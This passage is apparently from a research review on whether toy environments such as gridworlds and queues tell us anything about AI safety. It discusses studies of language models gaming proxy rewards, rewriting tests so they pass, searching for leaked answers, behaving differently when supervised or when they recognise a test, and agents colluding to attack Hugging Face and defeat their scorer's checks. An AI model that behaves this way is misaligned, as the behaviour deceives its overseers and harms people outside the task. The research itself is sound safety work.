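When calculating a confidence interval, the researcher should count each training run as one observation. Successive steps in a queue are closely related, so counting each step as an independent observation would make the interval far too narrow. To compare two rewards, the researcher can also pair the runs, use the same sequence of arrivals for both runs in a pair, and calculate an interval for the difference.

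### What Walton and Nicolosi's experiment can separate

Walton and Nicolosi (2026) used several of these tools. They trained REINFORCE, A2C and PPO, giving the neural network either the current queue length alone or the current length plus one step of the queue's history. They compared convergence speed, the amount of experience needed, the quality of the final policy, and *pseudo-regret*, a form of regret measured here against the best steady-state performance.

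With the queue length alone, all three came close to the exact optimum. A2C learned fastest, and REINFORCE needed about 11 times as much experience. But A2C produced long queues early in training, so it was not the safest of the three to train on a live queue.

The study covers only the left column of the four-policy table. It compares learned policies with an exact optimum for the same reward, which can show whether learning fell short. But a mistake in the reward would affect the optimum and the learned policies equally, so the comparison cannot reveal the apparent flaw described earlier, which makes the top speed best at every queue length.

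The design also leaves several causes of slow or incomplete learning mixed together:

| Possible cause | What the study compares | What would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | One reward for training and scoring | A second reward, solved exactly and used for training |
| Missing experience | Three algorithms that learn from their own actions | Restarts at chosen queue lengths, with every speed tried |
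| Poor state information | Queue length with and without history | A queue in which the history matters |
| Function approximation | Neural networks throughout | A lookup table with an entry for each length |
| Noisy gradients | Algorithms that differ in several ways | The same algorithm with exact gradients |

The comparison of states can't test whether the agent has enough information in this queue. Arrivals are random at a constant rate, and each service time depends only on the chosen speed, so the current queue length contains everything that helps to predict what happens next. History adds no useful information about the queue, so if including it changes the result, it has made the network's task easier or harder.

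A fair test would need a variable the agent cannot observe, such as an arrival rate that switches between busy and quiet periods. A queue that has just grown from three to six customers would then suggest a busy period, while one that has just shrunk from nine to six would suggest a quiet one. The best speed may differ between the two cases, although the queue length is the same. An agent that sees only the current length would fall short of the optimum even with the right reward, unlimited experience and a perfect lookup table.

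## Language models placed in the same small worlds

Most of the agents described so far began with no knowledge of their environment. A language model has already been trained on text about mazes, boats and goals, so it can infer the purpose of a grid. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested such models in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds.

At each step, the model receives the grid as rows of characters and replies with its reasoning and one of four moves. The prompt explains that the letter A marks the agent, lists the moves, and includes the last four observations and actions. It doesn't mention any goal, reward or danger. Çağatan and Zhao left these out because models might recognise a published test and recall the right answer, and because designers can rarely list every safe behaviour in advance.

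The paper tests four models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The Thinking version writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Each model played 100 episodes per environment, 20 for each of five random seeds, with at most 50 steps per episode. The table gives the average proxy reward followed by the average true reward, which the paper calls observed and hidden reward.

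| Environment | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Off-switch | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 |
| Sokoban | 37.4 / 28.5 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 42.4 / 34.1 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Boat Race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

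In Sokoban, a box blocks the short route to the goal, and the true reward subtracts up to 10 points if the agent pushes the box somewhere it can't be moved back from. Every model lost most of those points, with average deductions between 6.4 and 9.5, though Çağatan and Zhao do not consider the gap between the two scores large in this environment.

The models never saw the reward, so a high proxy score can only mean that they guessed the task in a way that happened to score well. Çağatan and Zhao nevertheless describe these results as models gaming the reward without any training. In Absent Supervisor, the models did not score very well even on the proxy. According to Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, crossing the forbidden tile earns a proxy reward of 47 without the supervisor and 17 with it, while the detour always earns 41. The true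 reward for crossing is always 17. A model that always took the detour would therefore have had a higher proxy reward than any of the four models, which seem to have walked straight to the goal whether or not the supervisor was present.

### Six laps or a two-tile loop

Boat Race produced the clearest difference between models. A lap takes eight steps, and the true reward adds 1 for each clockwise step and subtracts 1 for each step the other way. Qwen3 Thinking scored 48.4 out of a possible 50, or about six laps per episode. GPT-5-mini scored 12.7, or about a lap and a half. In one episode, it alternated between two cells from step 36 onwards. Its written reasoning a few steps later described this pattern, but it continued. Each model's averages were close across the five seeds, so luck does not explain the difference.

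Perfect laps and perfect back-and-forth movement each earn a proxy reward of 25 in 50 steps, as calculated for this report. GPT-5-mini earned only 9.4, so it did badly on both rewards.

More computation helped GPT-5-mini a little. Its true reward rose to 21.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Çağatan and Zhao call this comparable to 12.7, but it is two thirds higher. Letting the Instruct model generate as much text as the Thinking model did not help.

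Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether the Instruct model did worse because it lacked instructions. When they told it to complete laps, its true reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0 and its proxy reward from −19.9 to 6.8. They stress that it still did far worse than the Thinking model, which had no instructions, and conclude that vague prompts are not the main cause of the gap.

But the instruction closed 54 percent of the gap between the two models. Without it, the Instruct model drifted backwards around the track and lost proxy reward, which looks more like confusion about the task than exploitation of a loophole. The reported comparison covers only one model in one environment, so we don't know whether a stated goal would have stopped GPT-5-mini from looping.

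### Good scores from misunderstanding

In the off-switch environment, the agent should ignore the button that disables the stopping tile, so the true reward counts only episodes in which the tile does not stop it. Qwen3 Thinking scored 41.3, close to the maximum of 42.

Its transcripts show that it mistook the letter I, which marks the tile, for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and, when the tile stopped it, concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Its proxy and true scores together imply that the tile stopped it in 47 of the 100 episodes.

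The model behaved exactly as the designers wanted, but its score doesn't show whether it would still ignore the button if it knew what the button did. Pressing the button would increase the expected reward, because the longer route over it always earns 38, while the direct route earns 42 or −50 with equal probability. In Gallego's version, the prompts describe how each gridworld works, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the route over the button by default. The comparison is only suggestive because the models are different.

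Tomato Watering may contain a similar case. The Instruct model's two scores are identical, so it never used the bucket that makes every tomato look watered. It may have avoided the bucket deliberately or just never walked there. Its true score of 5.0 is well below the maximum of about 15, so it was not watering many tomatoes.

A third suspicious score comes from Whisky and Gold, an environment that Çağatan and Zhao describe as nearly solved. The agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to the goal for 5 extra points, but 90 percent of its later actions should then be random. The route around the flask earns at most 44 points, and GPT-5-mini averaged 47.9, so it must often have drunk the whisky. If it drank in 55 percent of episodes and then walked straight to the goal for a total of 51, the average and the spread would both roughly match the published figures. It therefore seems that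 the whisky never made the model's actions random. This may be because the whisky, as Leike and colleagues describe it, changes the agent's own exploration rate, and a language model has no such setting.

### Training on the proxy reward

Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller models, the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, to see how training changes these behaviours. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same starting situation several times (four in this study) and compares each attempt's total reward with the group's average. It then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

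Training worked well in one environment, where the agent must get past a lake of lava whose edges shift by a cell between training and testing. The untrained models scored about −50 or worse there, but after training, models of every size had learned to reach the goal.

In Boat Race, models of every size settled on moving back and forth. The two largest reached a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0. In Absent Supervisor, the 1.5B and 3B models also ended with a true reward near 0, far below their proxy reward. The table below compares the two largest models with three simple policies, whose scores were calculated for this report from Gallego's payoffs.

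| Policy in Absent Supervisor | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always cross the tile | 32 | 17 |
| Cross only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the detour | 41 | 41 |
| Trained 7B model, two of three runs | about 25 | about 10 |
| Trained 14B model | about 40 | about 25 |

The gap between the two rewards is about 15 points at both sizes. A 30-point penalty averages 15 points per episode if half of the episodes are unsupervised and the model crosses the tile in every unsupervised one.

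On the island, the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models learned to walk into the water. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook water for the goal, since entering either one ends the episode. The proxy makes this mistake more likely because it subtracts a point per step and has no separate penalty for drowning. Suppose three attempts end in the water after three steps and a fourth wanders for all 50. The drowned attempts score −3 each, above the group's average of −14.75, so GRPO reinforces them. If one attempt had reached the goal and scored about 46, the average would have been above −3 and GRPO would have discouraged drowning.

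The habit was probably there before training. The untrained models scored between −2 and −8 on the island, whereas wandering until time ran out would have scored −50, so most of their episodes must have ended in the water within a few steps. One of the three 14B runs learned to reach the goal, but the other two did not do so reliably. This result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 1 to 91 percent.

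### Four attempted fixes

Çağatan and Zhao first suspected that GRPO's feedback was too coarse, because it scores each attempt only by its total reward. They tried GiGPO, a variant that also compares different actions taken from the same state, but the results in Absent Supervisor and on the island did not change. They think the model never tried the better route, so the finer comparison had nothing to reward.

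Çağatan and Zhao then rewrote the prompt to encourage exploration, telling the model to value unvisited areas and to ask whether the obvious move was the best. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first but returned to the shortcut once it had found how much reward the shortcut gave. They conclude that the prompt delays the failure but does not prevent it.

Extending the visible history from two steps to ten was meant to help the model notice that it was repeating itself. The change made no difference in Absent Supervisor, and could hardly have done so, because the history resets each episode and the shortcut takes only three steps. Before the last step, the model has only two earlier steps to see, and the shorter history already showed both.

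The last attempted fix was an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for choosing its words more randomly. At a strength of 0.01, the models settled on the same strategies as before, and at 0.1 their text became incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao think this kind of randomness changes individual words, but finding a different route requires the model to stick with it for many steps. Random choices fail in Deep Sea for the same reason.

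### Does competence cause the failure?

Çağatan and Zhao attribute all of these failures to poor exploration, which they trace to the models' initial competence. They argue that a language model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it settles on a decent strategy before trying the alternatives. This explanation can be checked against the payoffs in each environment.

That explanation does not fit Boat Race. The trained models earned a proxy reward of 22 out of 25, already close to the maximum. Even if a model had sampled perfect laps, GRPO would not have favored them. The lap-completing policy, which Çağatan and Zhao call globally optimal, is the sole optimum only under the true reward.

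In Absent Supervisor, the explanation fits the smaller models better than the largest. Perfect optimization of the proxy would give a true reward of 29, which is 12 less than the safe policy earns. This is the reward loss defined in the previous section, and no amount of exploration can remove it. The rest of the loss comes from imperfect learning:

| Model | Total loss | Due to the reward | Due to learning |
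|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | about 31 | 12 | about 19 |
| 14B | about 16 | 12 | about 4 |

The 14B model's scores suggest that it discovered the safe route around the tile, although Çağatan and Zhao write that the models never do. Crossing the tile limits an episode's true reward to 17, so an average of 25 requires detours in at least a third of all episodes. Since the model crossed the tile in nearly every unsupervised episode, it must have taken the detour in at least two thirds of the supervised ones. It had learned to avoid the tile when supervised, which is what the proxy rewards.

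The island fits their diagnosis best, although mistaking water for a goal is a failure of competence. The goal earns far more than the water under the same reward, yet in most runs the model never learned to reach it. One run showed that a model could.

The untrained models also had little competence. In Absent Supervisor, the 1.5B and 7B models did not reach the goal in any of 50 episodes. Çağatan and Zhao use these scores to show, correctly, that training produced the gap between the rewards. The scores are also evidence against the idea that early skill hinders learning by reducing exploration. If it did, larger models should do worse, but true reward in Absent Supervisor rose with model size, from about 0 to 10 to 25.

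A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. The models may become competent early in training and then stop exploring, much as the agent in Shang and colleagues' example settles on a mediocre output. Testing this would require training the same models on the true reward, as in the four-policy comparison.

The 14B runs in Absent Supervisor and Boat Race ran out of computing budget before their scores settled, so the model's proxy reward of 40 might have risen further towards 44. One of the three 7B runs in Absent Supervisor stalled at a lower score.

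Errors in reading the grid add to the uncertainty. The 3B model sometimes recalled the grid incorrectly while reasoning about it, and in some cases it did worse than the 1.5B model. GPT-5-mini walked into the lava in one episode because it miscounted columns and wrongly placed itself beneath a gap. An agent that misreads its position can miss a good route even if it tends to explore.

### When the prompt states the rules

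Gallego's experiments use five of the same gridworlds but tell the models the rules, including the visible reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each plan a whole episode at once, and their weights never change. In Boat Race, which lasts 20 steps in this version, both models completed laps by default in all three random seeds. This supports the suspicion that withholding goals contributed to GPT-5-mini's loop, though the models differ and the word "clockwise" in the prompt may have been a hint.

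Stating the rules did not help in Absent Supervisor. With a fixed prompt, both models typically crossed the tile in every episode, including those where the supervisor punished them.

Gallego then let the models revise their own written instructions after every three episodes. Some saw only their reward, while others also received an unexplained warning after each unsafe action. The warnings usually led to safe behaviour within a round or two. In Absent Supervisor, Gemini reached the safe score of 41 in every seed. Sonnet's median true reward rose only from 17 to 25, although the paper's text gives 41 for both models.

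The warnings supply information about the true reward that the proxy lacks. Their success suggests that missing information was a large part of the problem, although a warning also gives a model a reason to try another route. Gallego reports that the method failed when the prompts included too little detail about how the environment worked, because the models could not generate alternatives.

Reflecting on reward alone had mixed effects. In Boat Race, Sonnet's median true reward fell from 20 to −10, which Gallego calls reward hacking. But its median proxy reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so reflection led the model to a policy that was worse on both measures. In Absent Supervisor, Gemini found the detour from reward alone in its median run, which makes sense because always taking the detour earns more proxy reward than always crossing.

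### Language models in bandit problems

A multi-armed bandit is an even smaller test of exploration. The agent repeatedly chooses among a few options, such as five coloured buttons, and learns each option's reward only by trying it. There is no map to misread, and the agent in these tests receives the true reward.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on such problems and identified three common failures. The models settled too early on the best option they had seen, favoured options that appeared often in their history, and failed to act on their own correct reasoning. GPT-5-mini's behaviour in Boat Race resembles the third failure, because the model identified its loop but stayed in it.

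Language models can earn more reward after training and still stop exploring too early. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandits, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating an algorithm that explores well. Their performance improved, but the paper links the gains to more sophisticated exploitation. These results make an exploration failure on the island more believable, since language models stop exploring too early even when the reward is correct.

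## What these results say about safety outside the toy

A language model that steps back and forth on a boat-race track harms nobody. The result matters for safety only if it supports a conclusion about some other system. There are four conclusions that a reader might draw:

- Things can go wrong in this way.
- An agent that fails in the toy will also fail in harder settings.
- An agent that passes in the toy is safe.
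- The failure rate in the toy predicts the rate in real use.

Only the claim about what can go wrong follows without further assumptions.

### What one failure proves

A single example can refute a claim that something never happens. The three-state world shows that an almost correct reward can lead to behaviour that is far from correct. The station with a reputation shows that an agent can fail to find the best policy even when its reward is correct and its measurements are accurate. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind both conclusions, and neither depends on how realistic the example is.

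A result from a toy environment applies to a real system only if that system meets the same conditions. The three-state result, for example, requires a large but rare reward and a proxy that rewards the agent too much for stopping on the way to it. An engineer can look for these conditions in a real system, but the toy provides no evidence about whether they hold there.

Researchers can also easily claim too much about the agent. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in research on AI misalignment, recommends that researchers state whether each claim is behavioural, functional or causal, and avoid words that imply intent unless they have causal evidence. It also recommends checking whether a well-known machine learning phenomenon would explain the same result. "The agent goes to the bucket" is a behavioural claim. Removing the bucket, as Opryshko and colleagues did, helps to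 show what causes the behaviour, but neither result shows that the agent is trying to deceive anyone.

### When a failure carries over to harder settings

Leike and colleagues suggested treating their gridworlds as "minimal safety checks". They argued that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such simple environments is unlikely to behave safely in complicated ones where safety is critical. This argument assumes that the failure comes from something general about the algorithm and that nothing in the harder setting corrects it.

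Both assumptions are plausible when the cause is a wrong reward. An algorithm that only maximizes the visible reward would still be rewarded for exploiting the same kind of loophole in a larger world. It may still behave well there if it can't find the loophole, just as the server limited to whole-number speeds behaved well under a very wrong reward.

Other failures depend on details of the algorithm. Leike and colleagues set Rainbow to learn from one step at a time, but noted that it quickly learns to avoid the whisky in the whisky environment if it uses three steps. Rainbow's good behaviour in the off-switch environment also depended on a small change to the program, which made the agent learn from the action it actually took when the interruption overrode the one it chose. We can't infer much from either result about a system with different settings.

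*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), which studies agents guided by formal rules about the order of events, distinguishes failures that disappear with more training from those that persist. In two gridworlds, the failure remained after a million or more episodes. In the whisky environment, the agent recovered under a broader test, so the paper reports slow or unstable learning there rather than an inability to learn.

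A capable agent can also fail in a toy environment because it lacks information that it would normally have. Çağatan and Zhao gave their models no goal, and one model did much better in Boat Race once they told it to complete laps.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

Leike and colleagues did not claim that passing their tests makes an agent safe. They warned that each performance function fits one environment and may not generalize, and that an agent trained with access to it would not represent progress. They also left out several safety problems, including those involving multiple agents, because these were harder to express as gridworlds. They recommended combining testing with other methods, such as formal verification and studying how a model works internally.

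An agent can pass a safety test because it is not capable enough to find the exploit, or because it misunderstands the environment, as when a model mistook the off-switch tile for an item to collect. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports cases in which agents performed a task capably but posed unacceptable risks that a score would not reveal.

An agent may also recognise the test. Leike and colleagues designed Absent Supervisor with this in mind, and compared the problem to diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. Unlike the gridworld agents, language models get no signal that a supervisor is present, but they are often good at recognising tests. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, but almost 100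 percent of traditional evaluation tasks.

A test can still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If real users set the same strange task, the model would probably be suspicious in real use too, so the test would still be representative. Toy environments are unlikely to meet that standard, because real users are unlikely to give a model a grid of letters with a supervisor in it.

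Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the same institute encountered the problem in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They tested whether several models in simulated cybersecurity exercises would attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessors, but it also reasoned more often that it might be in a test of its alignment, which may explain part of the improvement. The researchers excluded results from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from part of the study because the model was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the conclusions.

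In a solvable toy, a researcher can check a policy in every state and prove that it is safe there. Extending the proof to a real system requires showing that the toy includes everything that matters in that system.

### Why failure rates don't transfer

A small change in a toy environment's parameters can greatly affect how often an agent fails. In the earlier admission example, about one dispatcher in five stopped admitting profitable customers after a few slow services. The following figures are original calculations that vary only the true average service time.

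| Average service time | Average profit per customer | Dispatchers who end up refusing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 63% |

The algorithm and the mistake are the same in each row. The percentages predict how often a real dispatcher would get stuck only if the real service has the same costs and service times. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to real services. A dispatcher gets stuck more often when customers are only slightly profitable, because it takes less bad luck to make them look unprofitable.

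*From Rebound to Remedy* describes a similar dependence in language models. Two small models trained on programming problems were able to rewrite the program that tested their answers. On medium and hard problems, with all five random seeds, both models first rewrote the tests unsuccessfully, then tried to solve the problems honestly, and finally learned to replace the tests with ones that always passed. On easy and medium problems, one model kept solving the problems honestly, while the other still went back to rewriting the tests.

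The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. Both models returned to cheating sooner when the limit was lower, so they have no single hack rate. The experiments do support the more general claim that a model turns to cheating sooner when honest work rarely earns a reward.

Averaging over several toys doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on which toys are included. Gallego tested how well language models learn from safety warnings when half of the safe steps also trigger a false warning. True reward fell by 15 percent on average over five gridworlds, but by 59 percent in Absent Supervisor and not at all in two others.

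### "The designer chose the failure"

We can't tell from the tomato garden how common loopholes are, because a researcher put the bucket there deliberately, but people have found many loopholes that nobody added on purpose.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, including 16 new accounts from the scientists involved. It mostly leaves out staged demonstrations and focuses on behaviour that emerged while researchers were working on something else. In one case, an AI playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to feign success, much like an agent using the bucket that makes every tomato look watered. However, the editors chose these accounts because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such behaviour occurs either.

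Using someone else's environment also helps. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* draws partly on published gridworlds and specifications, and its researchers did not adjust the rewards in these to produce the failures they report.

### "Real agents know what people want"

A2C has no concept of a tomato and no way to infer that its designer wanted watered plants rather than a high count. A language model has that background knowledge, so it might avoid the bucket without a penalty. Gallego's results give this objection some support, since both models completed laps by default when the prompts explained the rules of Boat Race.

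A model that knows what people want may not act on it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person or that the model was on the real internet. The more edits they made, the more often the model correctly said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

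Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When asked only whether the target was a real person, just three models showed a clear gap.

Agents in gridworlds can fail because they have no information about the true goal. A model that knows what humans intend avoids this cause of failure, but the reward can still favour the wrong action, and training can still produce a model that answers a question correctly and then acts differently during a long task.

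### "Real services have people in them"

In real queues, customers complain, go elsewhere or learn to come at quieter times, and managers step in when the queue gets too long. The basic queue includes none of these responses, so its customers keep arriving at the same rate whatever the server does.

A toy can include some of these reactions. At the station with a reputation, customers stay away after slow service, which traps the careful agents. But the researcher sets a fixed rule for how these customers react, while real people can change how they react. OpenAI's researchers have the same concern about using old conversations to predict how a new model will behave, because users may adapt to what it can do.

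Conditions can also change without anyone reacting to the agent. In the single-server queue, a constant speed of 2 is best when one customer arrives per unit of time. If arrivals rise to 1.5, the cost of keeping the same speed is 14 percent higher than the cost at the new best speed of 2.5, and if they reach 2, the queue grows without limit (original calculations). The server has the correct reward and explored enough at the time, but its policy is out of date. An experiment that tests only for wrong rewards and poor exploration would miss this cause.

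The queueing studies provide little evidence about safety outside the toy environments. Most were written for operations research, to reduce costs or delays, rather than to test AI safety. When Mao and colleagues call their method safe, for example, they mean that it keeps queues from growing out of control. Using such a result as evidence about AI safety requires a separate argument.

### Coding agents that look for the answer

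Programming tasks are closer to real use. A typical training task gives the agent a project with a known bug and rewards it if the repaired program passes hidden tests. Since developers have usually fixed the bug already, the agent can sometimes find the fix in the project's version history.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 such tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. He removed later versions from the history, blocked the network and made the files read-only, so the agents could look for the answer but not find it. Eight of the nine models looked for it, searching the version history, then its internal storage, and sometimes the rest of the disk. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action Gui considers ordinary engineering. He did not test any GPT models.

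The models differed greatly. MiniMax M3.1 Flash looked for the answer in nine of the ten tasks from two of the projects. Kimi K2.7 had one flagged action, on the same task and of the same kind as Claude's. Attempts were more common on harder tasks, which matches what Roth and colleagues found in text games and what *From Rebound to Remedy* found in training. However, Gui measured difficulty by how much the score varied between runs. Scores on an impossible task would vary little, so his measure identifies tasks at the edge of what models can do.

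Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. That would fit the toys well, because copying the fix earns the same reward as working it out, just as going back and forth in Boat Race earns as much as racing. An agent may learn whichever it finds first, which on hard problems would usually be copying. This combines a wrong reward with an exploration problem. But Gui did not train any models, and testing his explanation would require training the same model with and without the leaks.

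### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

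About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They were looking for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them, and their main reason for the attack seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. Their reasoning showed that they realised the attack was out of scope and unethical.

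An impossible task is the extreme case of honest work that never earns a reward, so the toys would lead us to expect attempts to cheat. They would not have led us to expect much of what followed:

| Feature of the incident | In the toys? |
|---|---|
| A score that can rise without the intended work | Yes, as in Tomato Watering |
| Honest success that is rare or impossible | Partly, as in the harder text games |
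| Agents that investigate how they will be scored | Rarely, because most simply receive a reward |
| Agents that share what they learn | No |
| Agents that risk their own score to help others | No |
| Harm to people outside the task | Only as a number in the true reward |

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records to check how they had reached the answer, and they put a great deal of effort into defeating that check. A gridworld agent that learns only from rewards has no such beliefs about its evaluator.

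Testing agents one at a time could not have revealed the cooperation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this as a general limit of single-agent simulations. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their report does not compare the incident with a matched group of agents whose tasks were all possible. The incident is therefore good evidence of what such agents can do, but weaker evidence that the impossible tasks caused their behavior.

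### What would justify a claim about a larger system

A claim about a larger system should start with a clear statement of what the toy is for. *From Rebound to Remedy* is a good example, with its reservation about letting models rewrite the tests. The paper adds that restricting access to the tests would generally be simpler than the remedy it proposes. It describes the access as a realistic mistake in setting permissions, which means only that such a mistake could happen, not that it is typical.

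Finding the same result in a second environment is stronger evidence if that environment is independent of the first. Gallego repeated his gridworld experiments in five written scenarios about office and software work, such as moving a database, and both language models learned to avoid all warnings by the second round. But he built the scenarios to contain the same safety problems as the gridworlds, and the warnings were always accurate and immediate. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when the same problem is described in different words, but not that real workplaces contain that problem or would provide such warnings.

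The most convincing evidence would be a prediction that researchers fix in advance and then test in the larger system. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this with real conversations instead of toys in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an older OpenAI model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour appeared. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at results from real use, although the forecasts included an improvement to the method made after the model's release.

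The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparable cases where a behaviour's frequency changed by at least half, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But on average, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. For one kind of reward hacking, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved. If such differences cause errors this large even when the conversations are real, a toy environment has little chance of predicting how often a behaviour will occur outside it.

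Researchers could still use a toy to predict the direction of an effect in a larger system. For example, they could predict from the experiments on honest reward that coding agents will look for leaked answers less often if their training includes more tasks they can solve. Before training the larger model, they would write down how they will count attempts, how large a drop they expect and how many runs they need. They would also train a comparison model for the same length of time on the original tasks, with the same leaks available. Someone who did not build the toy would choose the projects. If both models look for leaked answers equally often, the toy's explanation does not hold for that system, even if it still holds in the toy.
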